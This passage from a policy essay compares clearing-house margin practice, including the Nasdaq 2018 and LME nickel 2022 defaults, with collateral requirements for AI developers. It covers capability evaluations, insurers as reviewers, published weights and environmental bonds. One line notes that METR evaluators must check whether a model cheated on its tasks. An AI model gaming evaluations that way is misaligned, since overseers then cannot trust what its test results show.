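A committee of central banks and an organization of securities regulators jointly publish the international standards for these tests. Their guidance, CPMI-IOSCO's *Resilience of central counterparties (CCPs)* (2017), discusses two minimum levels. Cover 1 means holding enough to survive the default of the member that, together with its affiliates, would cause the largest loss in "extreme but plausible market conditions". Cover 2 means holding enough for the two members that would cause the largest losses. Clearing houses that handle more complex products,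 or that matter to several countries' financial systems, must meet Cover 2.

Suppose the three largest losses beyond initial margin are $400 million, $250 million and $200 million. Cover 1 requires $400 million and Cover 2 requires $650 million. A European rule that Armenti and Crépey describe requires the largest loss or the sum of the second and third, whichever is greater, which here is $450 million.

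CPMI-IOSCO treats Cover 1 and Cover 2 as minimums and expects each clearing house to consider how many members could plausibly default together. It also tells clearing houses not to count margin that a member owes but has not paid, or voluntary deposits above the requirement, since a member could withdraw those deposits in a crisis.

When a member defaults, the clearing house uses these funds in a fixed order, known as the default waterfall. The table follows the order in *The end of the waterfall*, a paper on clearing houses' resources.

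| Order | Money used | Who bears the loss | Does the clearing house already hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defaulter's initial margin | The defaulter | Yes |
| 2 | The defaulter's contribution to the default fund | The defaulter | Yes |
| 3 | A limited slice of the clearing house's own capital | Its owners | Yes |
| 4 | The other members' contributions to the default fund | Surviving members | Yes |
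| 5 | Further calls on members, and possibly more of the clearing house's capital | Surviving members and the owners | Only the capital |
| 6 | Recovery measures, such as withholding part of traders' gains or cancelling contracts | Mostly traders who were owed money | No |

Some clearing houses put their own capital alongside or after the members' contributions instead of before them. Putting it before them gives the owners a reason to watch members closely, since the owners then lose money before any surviving member does.

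Losses rarely get past the second row, but a few clearing houses have failed, including one in Paris in 1974 after an upheaval in sugar futures, one in Kuala Lumpur in 1983, and one in Hong Kong in 1987.

### Why faster calls do not cure a jump

If the member with $33 million of initial margin loses $500 million in a jump and cannot pay the clearing house, the margin leaves $467 million of the loss uncovered.

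Calling for collateral more often can increase the shortfall from a jump, because the formula requires less initial margin when ordinary losses have less time to build up. More frequent calls shorten only the wait since the last call, so suppose the clearing house also sells positions faster, and the margin period of risk falls from two days to half a day. Initial margin scales with the square root of that period, so it falls by half, to about $16.5 million. The same jump now leaves about $483.5 million uncovered.

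That reduction makes sense for ordinary losses. A member that loses $10 million a day for 50 days also loses $500 million, but the clearing house collects $10 million after each day. If the member stops paying on the thirtieth day, the clearing house has already collected for the first 29 days and can close the position before most of the remaining losses occur.

A 99% standard leaves out the jump even when its probability is estimated correctly. If the jump has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a year has 250 trading days, the chance that it falls within a particular two-day window is 1% × 2/250, or 0.008%. The standard allows a 1% chance that losses will exceed the margin in that window, which is 125 times as high. Adding the jump to the model would raise the $33 million margin by only about $42,000, and even at 99.99% confidence the margin would be about $58 million. Cutting the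 window to half a day lowers the chance per window to 0.002%, but a year then has four times as many windows, so the annual chance is still 1%.

Expected shortfall does include the jump, but gives it little weight. In the example, the jump raises the 99% figure from about $38 million to about $41 million.

Past prices are no better a guide. Clearing houses use two to five years of data in practice, according to *The end of the waterfall*. An event with a 1% annual probability would be missing from a five-year record about 95% of the time. If it did appear, it would affect two of the roughly 1,250 overlapping two-day windows (0.16%), so a margin set to cover 99% of the windows could still not cover it.

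The choice of model can matter more than the stated confidence level. *The end of the waterfall* points out that a 99.75% standard with a normal distribution may produce less margin than a 99% standard with one that allows for extreme losses. It adds that two clearing houses' charges for identical positions can differ by up to 50%. A law that specified only a percentage would therefore leave the required amount largely undetermined.

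*A General Framework for the Benchmark pricing in a Fully Collateralized Market (2015)* considers a contract whose parties post full cash collateral and adjust it continuously, with no minimum payment. Even with continuous revaluation, gap risk remains because the value of the contract or the collateral may jump at the moment one party defaults.

### When a default moves the price

Credit default swaps show how such a jump can happen. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a named company defaults on its debts. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of protection on a steelmaker from a bank. On Monday the swap is worth $5 million to the fund, and the bank has posted $5 million of collateral. On Tuesday the bank fails. Investors immediately decide that the steelmaker is more likely to fail too, perhaps because the bank was its main lender, and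 the swap's value rises to $20 million. The fund holds $5 million and must claim the other $15 million from a bankrupt bank.

Revaluing the swap every second would not have helped, because its value jumped at the same moment that the bank stopped paying.

Damiano Brigo, a mathematician at Imperial College London, and several co-authors measured this effect in a model. *CCPs, Central Clearing, CSA, Credit Collateral and Funding Costs Valuation FAQ* (Brigo and Pallavicini, 2013) reports the results as a credit valuation adjustment, the reduction in a contract's value due to the counterparty's possible default. With regular collateral, the adjustment for interest rate swaps was below two basis points (0.02 percentage points).

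The results for credit default swaps were very different. When the seller's default and the named company's default were unrelated, collateral cut the adjustment from 10 basis points to zero. When the two were highly correlated, about 60 basis points remained, close to the figure without collateral. On a $100 million contract, that would be $600,000.

The reason is easier to see in the equations of a more technical paper. Brigo and Pallavicini (2013), in *CCP Cleared or Bilateral CSA Trades with Initial/Variation Margins*, divide the shortfall at a default into three parts:

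- *Mismatch* is the contract's value just before the default, minus the variation margin already paid.
- *Contagion* is the change in value at the moment of default, minus the initial margin held against it.
- *Market movement* is the change in value between the default and the closing of the position, minus the rest of the initial margin.

In the fund's case, the mismatch is zero because the bank had posted the full $5 million. Contagion is $15 million because the fund held no initial margin. If the swap gains another $2 million while the fund looks for a replacement, market movement is $2 million. Variation margin can remove only the mismatch, because the last payment comes before the other two changes. Initial margin can reduce those two but, according to the paper, cannot eliminate them.

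Brigo and Pallavicini assume no contagion for interest rate swaps, because rates do not normally jump when one trader defaults. They call the credit default swap a "pathological case", and it does seem to be an exception among derivatives. An AI developer may be closer to that exception because it carries wrong-way risk, meaning that it tends to owe the most when it is least able to pay.

### Nasdaq Clearing in 2018

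Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, bet that electricity prices in Germany and the Nordic countries would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed the prices apart. On September 10, 2018, he failed to pay a margin call from Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden in full, and he went into default the next morning. The BIS Quarterly Review's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) describes how Nasdaq had calculated his initial margin.

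For each of the two markets, Nasdaq required collateral meant to cover 99.2% of the previous year's two-day price movements, plus 25% of the largest such movement. It then gave Aas a 50% offset because it assumed German and Nordic prices would continue to move together. For example, if each side of the bet had required €100 million on its own, he would have posted €100 million in total instead of €200 million. Aas lost money when the two prices diverged, so the offset was most generous in the situation that would ruin him.

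Nasdaq also required no extra collateral from Aas for the size of his position, though it made up a large share of a Nordic power market that had been shrinking for a decade. Selling such a position quickly tends to move the price against the seller. Nasdaq invited four other members to bid, and the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the other members' €166 million default fund covered the remaining €107 million, which used up almost two-thirds of the fund.

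Aas's total collateral is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the offset alone caused the loss. Without the offset, he would have had to post twice as much collateral for the same position. That would have been enough if he had posted at least €114 million with the offset. The higher requirement might also have persuaded him to take a smaller position, which would have been a benefit in itself.

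Ten years earlier, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had defaulted on a far larger portfolio at a London clearing house: 66,390 interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion. Closing them used about a third of the margin that Lehman had posted, and neither the clearing house nor its members lost anything.

The portfolio was fairly balanced, so gains on some trades offset losses on others. It was also in a much larger market, so the clearing house could hedge the main risks, which made it safe to hold auctions over several weeks. Aas's portfolio, by contrast, was one concentrated bet in a thin market. The BIS Quarterly Review also notes a suggestion that competition between clearing houses sometimes affects margins, which would help explain why a clearing house might collect too little margin from a large customer.

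### Nickel in London in 2022

In the nickel crisis of March 2022, the price rose over several days, and the clearing house had time to call for collateral repeatedly. These calls helped push the price up.

Tsingshan, a large producer of nickel and stainless steel, had bet that nickel's price would fall, using contracts for between 100,000 and 300,000 metric tons. Only about a fifth of the bet was on the London Metal Exchange. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which the exchange and its clearing house, LME Clear, could not fully see.

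Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine on February 24. Fear of sanctions lifted the nickel price from about $27,000 a ton to $29,100 on March 4 and $50,300 on March 7. In the early hours of March 8 it briefly passed $101,000.

Each price rise brought new demands for variation margin, and the growing volatility also led LME Clear to raise initial margin. Heilbron (2025), in *Lessons From Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022*, estimates that Tsingshan faced calls of about $1.1 billion on its cleared contracts and perhaps $4.4 billion on its private ones. Traders who had bet on a fall could escape further calls only by buying nickel to close their positions, and those purchases raised the price again. Heilbron adds that other traders may have bought nickel to drive up the price, expecting to sell it later to traders desperate to buy.

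The money already in place was far too small. A margin breach occurs when a variation margin call exceeds the initial margin in an account, though it causes no loss if the member pays. The largest breach at LME Clear that quarter was $2.0 billion, or 182% of its $1.1 billion default fund. At the large clearing houses Heilbron uses for comparison, no breach had exceeded 50% of the clearing house's default fund.

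On the morning of March 8, LME Clear would normally have called for another $19.75 billion at 7:30, payable by 9:00. The exchange estimated that seven members would have defaulted, with losses of about $2.6 billion. Their initial margin would have covered about half of this. The rest would have used up the default fund and left $220 million unpaid. The surviving members would have had to pay $1.17 billion to cover that amount and refill the fund. This would have put five more at risk of default and added $170 million of losses. In total, 12 of the 45 members were at risk.

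These are projections of defaults that never happened, and the exchange submitted them in court to defend its conduct. Heilbron also thinks the assumption that LME Clear would refill the fund immediately may have been too pessimistic. But the first-round figures do not depend on it and already exceed the money available.

The exchange prevented the defaults. Before 7:30, LME Clear froze margin requirements at the March 7 closing price. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 and, at noon, cancelled every nickel trade made that day. This erased about $1.3 billion of gains and losses. Traders who had sold at the high prices lost their profits. Among them, the hedge fund Elliott sued for $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street sued for $15 million. The High Court upheld the exchange's power to cancel the trades.

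Tsingshan still needed emergency credit from a group of banks and an agreement from its brokers to pause margin calls.

Cancellation protected LME Clear's members and also its own $22.75 million of capital at risk, which the waterfall would have consumed before the other members' money. Heilbron argues that a clearing house that can avoid such losses has less reason to monitor its members. The argument seems sound, but $22.75 million was small beside projected losses of $2.6 billion, so the incentive may already have been weak. Cancelling trades worked because the losses were claims between traders, but nobody could cancel the damage an AI accident did to a hospital or a power grid.

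The nickel case therefore shows that collateral calls can fail even when losses are not instantaneous. A clearing house can demand $19.75 billion within 90 minutes, but its members may be unable to find the money, and trying to raise it may make the losses worse.

### How clearing houses prepare for jumps

The most direct remedy is a jump-to-default charge, which requires collateral for a specified sudden loss, however unlikely. Suppose a member has sold $500 million of protection on one company, and creditors would recover 40% of what the company owes them. If the company failed overnight, the member would owe $300 million. A full charge collects that $300 million in advance. The clearing house has to estimate the size of the loss but does not multiply it by a probability of 0.008%.

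A full charge is expensive. In the earlier example, the member would have to post another $467 million of collateral, which would cost about $23 million a year at the assumed five-point cost of capital. The loss it covers has a 1% annual chance of happening, so the extra collateral would pay out less than $5 million a year on average.

Sharing the cost through a default fund is much cheaper. Suppose ten members each face a possible $500 million jump, and each has posted $33 million of initial margin. A Cover 2 fund needs $934 million, or about $93 million from each member, which costs each about $4.7 million a year. This works if the jumps are independent, because three or more members are then extremely unlikely to default at once. If one event struck all ten members and none could pay, losses beyond initial margin would total $4.67 billion, and the fund would cover only a fifth of them.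 The members' contributions might also be hard to replace, as the nickel projections suggest.

The protection provided by a default fund sized by stress tests therefore depends on which scenarios are chosen and how many simultaneous defaults they include. Clearing houses can instead charge a member more for unusual risks in its own position. CPMI-IOSCO lists extra charges for wrong-way risk, concentrated positions and markets where selling is difficult. It accepts that calculating these charges may have to rely on judgment, or be deliberately conservative, when past prices do not reveal the risk.

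Concentration charges address the mistake at Nasdaq. If a position would take ten days to sell instead of two, and stayed at its full size throughout, the formula would give an initial margin of about $74 million instead of $33 million. An additional charge could cover the fall in price caused by the sale itself. Neither the larger margin nor the additional charge would come close to covering a $500 million jump. A clearing house must also know about a position to charge for it. After the nickel crisis, the London Metal Exchange began requiring members to report their private nickel contracts and limited how far prices could move in a day.

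Another group of remedies limits procyclicality, the tendency of margin requirements to rise in a crisis, when members can least afford to pay. UK law requires clearing houses to use at least one of three methods:

- Add a buffer of at least 25% to initial margin, which members may draw down when calculated requirements rise sharply.
- Give at least 25% of the weight in the calculation to data from periods of stress.
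- Keep margin at least as high as it would be if the clearing house measured volatility over ten years.

With a 25% buffer, the member in the example posts about $41 million instead of $33 million. Its daily volatility can then rise from $10 million to $12.5 million before the clearing house asks for more initial margin. The buffer makes sudden demands for cash smaller and less frequent, but it requires more collateral in quiet times. It does not reduce variation margin calls, which made up most of the pressure on Tsingshan. It also does little about a jump, since an extra $8 million barely changes a $467 million shortfall.

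Members and regulators still disagree about how quickly margin should respond to new information. The derivatives trade association ISDA says the market turmoil of March 2020 and the 2022 crisis in British government bonds showed how sharply and unpredictably margin requirements can rise. But a model that responds slowly can leave a clearing house with too little collateral. *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* (Clancy, 2026) reports banks' complaints that newer models based on loss quantiles avoid some abrupt increases but are less predictable and sometimes set margin too low.

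The 2017 guidance is still the international reference, but it is being revised. In May 2026, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) proposed additions on the transparency and responsiveness of initial margin, with comments due by June 30. No final version appears to have been published by early December. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CPMI and IOSCO consultation on updated guidance and public disclosures* (2026), the proposals cover tools for members to simulate future margin calls, measures of how strongly margin reacts to the market, and the governance of margin models. They would make margin calls easier to foresee, which helps members keep enough cash ready, but they would not create any new minimum amount of collateral.

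Britain is also revising its rules. Wraight (2026) reports in *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* that the Bank of England's near-final rulebook reduces a planned second layer of their own capital that clearing houses would have to put at risk. The Bank expects to issue final rules in 2027, and clearing houses will have until April 1, 2028, to comply.

For products too new to have a useful price history, CPMI-IOSCO recommends looking at how similar products have behaved, trying several historical periods and adopting the most conservative resulting margin. This method requires a similar product with recorded prices. AI risk has no market price, so a regulator would have to base its collateral calls on something else.

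## Reviewing an AI developer's collateral at intervals

A regulator could use six kinds of information to adjust a developer's collateral over time. None is a price for the risk itself, and most depend on the developer's cooperation.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What a model can do | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access | Ability says little about how much harm will follow |
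| Incident and near-miss reports | Failures that have already happened | Mostly the developer | A developer that looks harder for failures reports more of them |
| Safeguards | Precautions against accidents and misuse | The developer | A precaution can exist on paper and work badly |
| Scale of deployment | How many people and systems an accident could reach | The developer, though an auditor can check its records | A model can cause harm before anyone deploys it |
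| Insurers' quotes | What an insurer expects to pay, up to the policy limit | Insurers | Losses above the limit do not affect the price |
| Credit or share price | What lenders and investors expect to receive | Financial markets | Harm to outsiders counts only if the developer will have to pay for it |

### What the measures can show

Capability tests are probably the best source of early warning, because testers can run them before any harm occurs. Governments can also run their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, building harder tests as the models improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, did significantly better than its predecessors in simulated multi-step attacks.

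Even when a developer shows its evidence to an outside evaluator, other people may be unable to check the evaluator's conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. A developer disputing a $10 billion collateral call would want to see the evidence behind it, and so would a victim who thought the call was too low. A collateral law would therefore need to give the regulator, and probably a court, full, confidential access to such evidence.

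A more basic problem with incident reports is that a developer has a reason not to file them if each one can raise its collateral. A near miss that added $2 billion to the requirement would cost the developer $100 million a year, if capital again costs five percentage points more than safe securities earn. The regulator could reduce this incentive by adding less for an incident the developer discloses than for one it hides.

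Even an honest developer would miss some incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) points out that if a criminal uses an AI model to find a software flaw and write the attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Counts of events can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. After Anthropic gave selected organizations Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the program also offered up to $100 million in free usage, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that some of the increase may reflect spending on the search instead of a better model.

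A regulator would most like to reward safeguards, but a list of them is weak evidence of how well a company is protected. A company can require a second login step and forget to turn it on for some old accounts. It is also hard to learn from past failures which safeguards work. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites an IBM study in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI systems. Without the figure for companies that had no breach, this does not show how much access controls help.

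Scale of deployment is easier to verify. An auditor can count paying customers, or the computers on which an AI agent has permission to act. The collateral would be multiplied by that count, much as American insurers base premiums for workplace injury insurance on an employer's estimated payroll and correct the bill at the end of the year. The payroll method works because the injury rate per dollar of wages is fairly stable, whereas the risk per user of an AI model could change with the next version.

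Insurers' quotes, if they exist, are the closest thing to a market price for the risk. State insurance commissioners have reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A refusal to quote might mean that a developer is dangerous, or only that the insurer does not understand the business.

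Share prices exist for listed developers, but they measure something else. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

*value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)*

Here *E(X)* is the investor's expected return, *σ(X)* measures how widely returns vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. The expected return leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. A new model that doubles both a developer's expected profit and the expected harm to other people could therefore raise the share price. A developer's borrowing cost has a similar flaw, since it reflects the chance of default for any reason, including a bad investment in data centers.

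Both prices are more useful for estimating how much victims could recover from the developer after an accident. But if a rule required more collateral whenever the share price fell, the developer would have to post it when money was hardest to raise, as happened to traders in the nickel crisis.

### What a developer and the public gain from review

Reviewing collateral at intervals ties up less capital than collecting the largest plausible amount at the start. Suppose a developer's models justify $10 billion of collateral this year, $25 billion next year and $50 billion the year after, and that holding collateral costs the developer 5% of its value each year. Depositing $50 billion at the start would cost $7.5 billion over the three years, while raising the deposit each year would cost $4.25 billion. But if an accident caused $50 billion of harm in the first year, only $10 billion of collateral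 would be available to compensate victims.

Review also lets the amount change with the risk. A legislature that fixes one number in a statute has to guess how capable and how widely used the models will be years later. If it sets the amount too high, it may drive out developers whose models turn out to be fairly safe.

Precautions could greatly reduce a developer's collateral costs. On the loss curves used earlier, cutting the annual chance of a covered event from 2% to 1% lowers the loss exceeded with 0.01% annual probability by about $58 billion with an exponent of 1.1, and by about $12.5 billion with an exponent of 1.5. If a developer had to post collateral equal to that loss, the reduction would save it between roughly $600 million and $2.9 billion a year in capital costs, so it would have good reason to pay $80 million a year for a precaution with that effect.

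A review can reward a developer for a precaution that halves the risk of an accident only if the regulator bases the amount of collateral on a quantile of possible losses and can tell that the risk has halved. If the regulator instead requires enough collateral to cover the worst credible case, the amount stays the same when that case becomes less likely. The review would then reward only precautions that make the accident smaller, such as limiting how many systems one AI agent can reach.

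### Insurers as reviewers

Private reviewers might judge precautions better than a government office could. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot program that allows the state to approve up to five such organizations.

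Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a developer would normally choose and pay its own auditor, so lenient auditors would win more business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed in the same way to please the companies whose securities they rated. The government could revoke lenient auditors' licenses, but it would need experts able to second-guess them, and a main reason for using private auditors was that the government lacked such experts.

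Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the reviewing. Insurers have reason to price the risk accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. They could hire the same specialists an auditor would. Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. This arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, but AI accidents may hurt people who never chose the product.

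Weil proposes basing premiums on the computation used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and the scope of deployment, so the insurer would not need a record of past disasters. Premiums would include a surcharge where the evidence is unclear. For instance, if the evidence is consistent with an annual risk of either 0.5% or 2%, the insurer could charge for 2% until the developer supplied better evidence.

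Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways of expanding that market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy respectively, the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, offer discounts for them, and update policies every year to keep up with new threats.

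The market grew, but the rest mostly did not happen. Companies had no duty to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. They assessed customers with long questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to spend more on security. Despite yearly updates, a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. An insurer that insisted on a thorough technical inspection risked losing the customer to a rival that required only a questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record.

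This evidence exposes a weakness in Weil's argument. An insurer can remain profitable if it is right about its customers on average, even if it can't tell the careful ones from the careless. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent. But a regulator setting one developer's collateral needs to judge that developer accurately.

Still, a few AI developers buying billions of dollars of cover would be unlike thousands of ordinary companies buying cyber policies. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. An insurer like that could probably afford to examine a frontier developer properly.

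It is harder to say whether they would know what to look for. Nuclear engineers broadly understand what makes a reactor safer, but there is much less agreement about what makes an AI model safer. Experience with other catastrophes suggests that insurers can price a danger they have identified, even with poor data, but do badly with dangers that nobody has thought of. One of Trout's examples is terrorism insurers before September 11.

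An insurer also has little reason to study losses beyond its own limit, because they cost it nothing extra. Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the largest dangers. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with compulsory incident reports and audits. The United States did not pass a broad reporting law for cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California first required companies to disclose breaches of personal data. The two approaches are compatible, and insurers would assess risk better with data from compulsory reporting.

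### How quickly a review goes out of date

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, the measure therefore grows by a factor of

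*2^(t/3.6)*

A regulator also needs time to test a model, set the amount of collateral and collect it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether a model cheated. The last column of the table assumes a total delay of a month and a half.

| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews | Growth by the time new collateral arrives |
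|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Three months | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| One year | 10-fold | 13-fold |

Annual reviews look far too slow, which counts against relying on yearly insurance renewals, although Weil would also have insurers reassess a developer after major changes. Moving from quarterly to monthly reviews helps less than it first appears, because the delay stays the same.

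The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single measurement. METR (2026) warned in March that its measurements were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, partly because it had only about 230 tasks and none took longer than 30 hours. Time horizons double in 3.6 months, so an error of that size is larger than the change a quarterly review is meant to detect. Some of the error would affect successive models equally, so a comparison between them might be more accurate than either measurement.

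*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports the trend after allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even if the current doubling time is off by 10%, annual growth is still between 8-fold and 13-fold, so a regulator could reasonably use the trend to decide how often to hold reviews.

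Time horizons should not determine the amount of collateral, because the length of the tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to the harm it could do. An AI agent with the wrong permissions can delete a hospital's records in seconds, while a model that works through a 27-hour programming problem may harm nobody. The tests used to measure time horizons also provide little information about biology, where the costliest accidents might begin.

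If a regulator made collateral proportional to the time horizon, a $5 billion requirement would grow tenfold within a year, to $50 billion. If potential harm grew only with the square root of the time horizon, about $16 billion would be enough. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, or whether any steady relationship exists.

The scale is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tests may also overstate how well models do ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The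 extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

A test of hacking ability is closer to a covered event, but hacking ability does not grow smoothly either. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. If models had been on trend at the previous quarterly review, a regulator expecting three months of progress would have seen about ten months' worth.

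An early review might have missed the jump. Some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close in hacking ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the organizations chosen to use the model received the much stronger April version. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two companies' models were also too easy. Both scored near the maximum, and the difference became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks. A regulator should therefore insist on testing the version that people will use, and should treat a nearly perfect score as a sign that the test is too easy to show differences in ability.

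### Why an AI model is harder to margin than a trade

A clearing house usually sees a member's losses while they are still small. With AI, the first clear sign of trouble may be a large loss, in which case even daily reviews would not help.

Regulators may get useful warnings. Weil cites a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. A regulator could have responded by demanding more collateral. But such a demand has to come before the disaster, while the developer can still pay.

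The regulator also needs a way to respond if the developer refuses to pay. The closest equivalent to closing a defaulter's position is to order the developer to switch off the model, which is possible if the model runs only on servers the developer controls. A shutdown would stop new harm from that source, but faulty code the model had already written would remain in other companies' systems. The shutdown would also cut off revenue the developer might have used to pay.

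A developer can't switch off a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Anyone can copy the weights and run them on other computers, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model would not remove those copies. Theft of the weights creates the same problem. In clearing terms, the position can never be closed out, so no margin period of risk is long enough.

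Periodic review loses most of its value in this case. The regulator can still demand more money if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but the developer can no longer reduce the danger by withdrawing the model. A developer that has gone out of business will not pay, while its model may stay in use for years.

Yearly insurance leaves a similar gap. Trout distinguishes policies that cover incidents during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives, from policies that cover only claims made during that year. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in 2027, its insurer declines to renew the policy in 2028, and someone uses the weights to attack a power grid in 2029. A 2027 policy that covers only claims made that year would pay nothing. A 2027 policy that covers incidents would pay only if a court treated the publication, rather than the attack, as the incident. A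 regulator that accepts insurance for published weights should therefore require cover that lasts several years from release.

### Reviews by date and reviews before release

Reviews on fixed dates are simple to administer, and a developer can plan its finances around them. They are also easy to exploit. Under quarterly reviews, a developer reviewed on January 1 could release a much more dangerous model on January 2 and operate it for three months without posting more collateral.

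The alternative is to require a review before certain decisions. Weil suggests that insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run, when it moves from controlled access to published weights, or when a model shows abilities beyond those already evaluated. A regulator could also require a review before other expansions of access, such as letting a model make payments or control industrial equipment.

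A regulator reviewing collateral before training would have little evidence to use, because no finished model exists to test. It would know the planned amount of computation and the developer's security arrangements, and could use them to set collateral for accidents during training and internal testing. It could set a new amount after testing the finished model.

A major advantage of reviewing collateral before a model's release is that the regulator can refuse permission until the developer posts the required amount. The developer is normally still solvent and wants to start selling the model. If it doesn't pay, the release is only delayed. If the regulator instead discovers a shortfall at a scheduled review, it must either shut down a product that customers already depend on or let it keep running with too little cover.

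Even a careful review before release will miss some changes. Users may combine a released model with new tools, or run many copies as a team, and get abilities that testers never saw. Small updates can also add up. Five updates that each raise a model's score by 12% together raise it by 76%, about as much as time horizons grow in a quarter, though none may look large enough to need a review. The rule should therefore require each update to be measured against the last version the regulator fully tested.

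The danger can grow without any change to the model. Criminals find new uses for existing tools, as cyber insurers learned from the rise in ransomware. More hospitals or power companies may depend on the same model, so one failure affects all of them. If someone steals the weights, more people gain access to the model without the developer's consent.

A regulator would need both scheduled reviews and immediate reports of serious incidents and suspected theft, because scheduled reviews can catch only some changes in risk. Quarterly reviews seem a sensible starting point at the present pace. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the regulator can begin with a moderate deposit and correct it later, though a sudden accident may happen first. For published weights, the review before release is the last one at which the developer can still avoid the risk, so the regulator should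 set the deposit on the assumption that it will collect nothing more afterward.

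## Environmental bonds as deposits for the worst case

A regulator who may not get another chance to collect needs the whole deposit at the start. Around 1990, two economists proposed an assurance bond large enough to cover the worst plausible outcome, for industries so new that nobody knew what damage they might do. American regulators have long required simpler bonds for mines and oil wells, but have often set them far below the eventual cost, even when that cost was easy to foresee.

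### A deposit against the worst believable loss

Environmental bonds grew out of refundable deposits that encourage recycling. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, traces the idea to a "materials-use fee" that Robert Solow and another economist separately recommended in the early 1970s. The buyer of a harmful material would pay in advance the cost to society if the material ended up in the environment in the most harmful way, and would get a refund for disposing of it safely.

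That fee works when people know the possible harms. Perrings extends it to unprecedented activities, whose possible harms are not all known. The paper's example of an unwelcome surprise is thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women had taken before doctors found that it caused severe birth defects.

Without past accidents to count, a regulator cannot calculate an expected loss. Perrings therefore borrows from the economist G. L. S. Shackle's theory of decisions made in ignorance. The regulator lists the outcomes it can imagine and asks how much each would surprise it. The *focus loss*, which need not be probable, is the outcome that stands out as both very costly and easy to believe. Perrings suggests that the Chernobyl disaster made people much readier to believe that a meltdown could happen at similar plants, though it may not have changed the probability of one.

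The bond that a company holds in year *t* against harm expected in year *k* is

*W(k, t) = f[E(k, t) + C(k, t)]*

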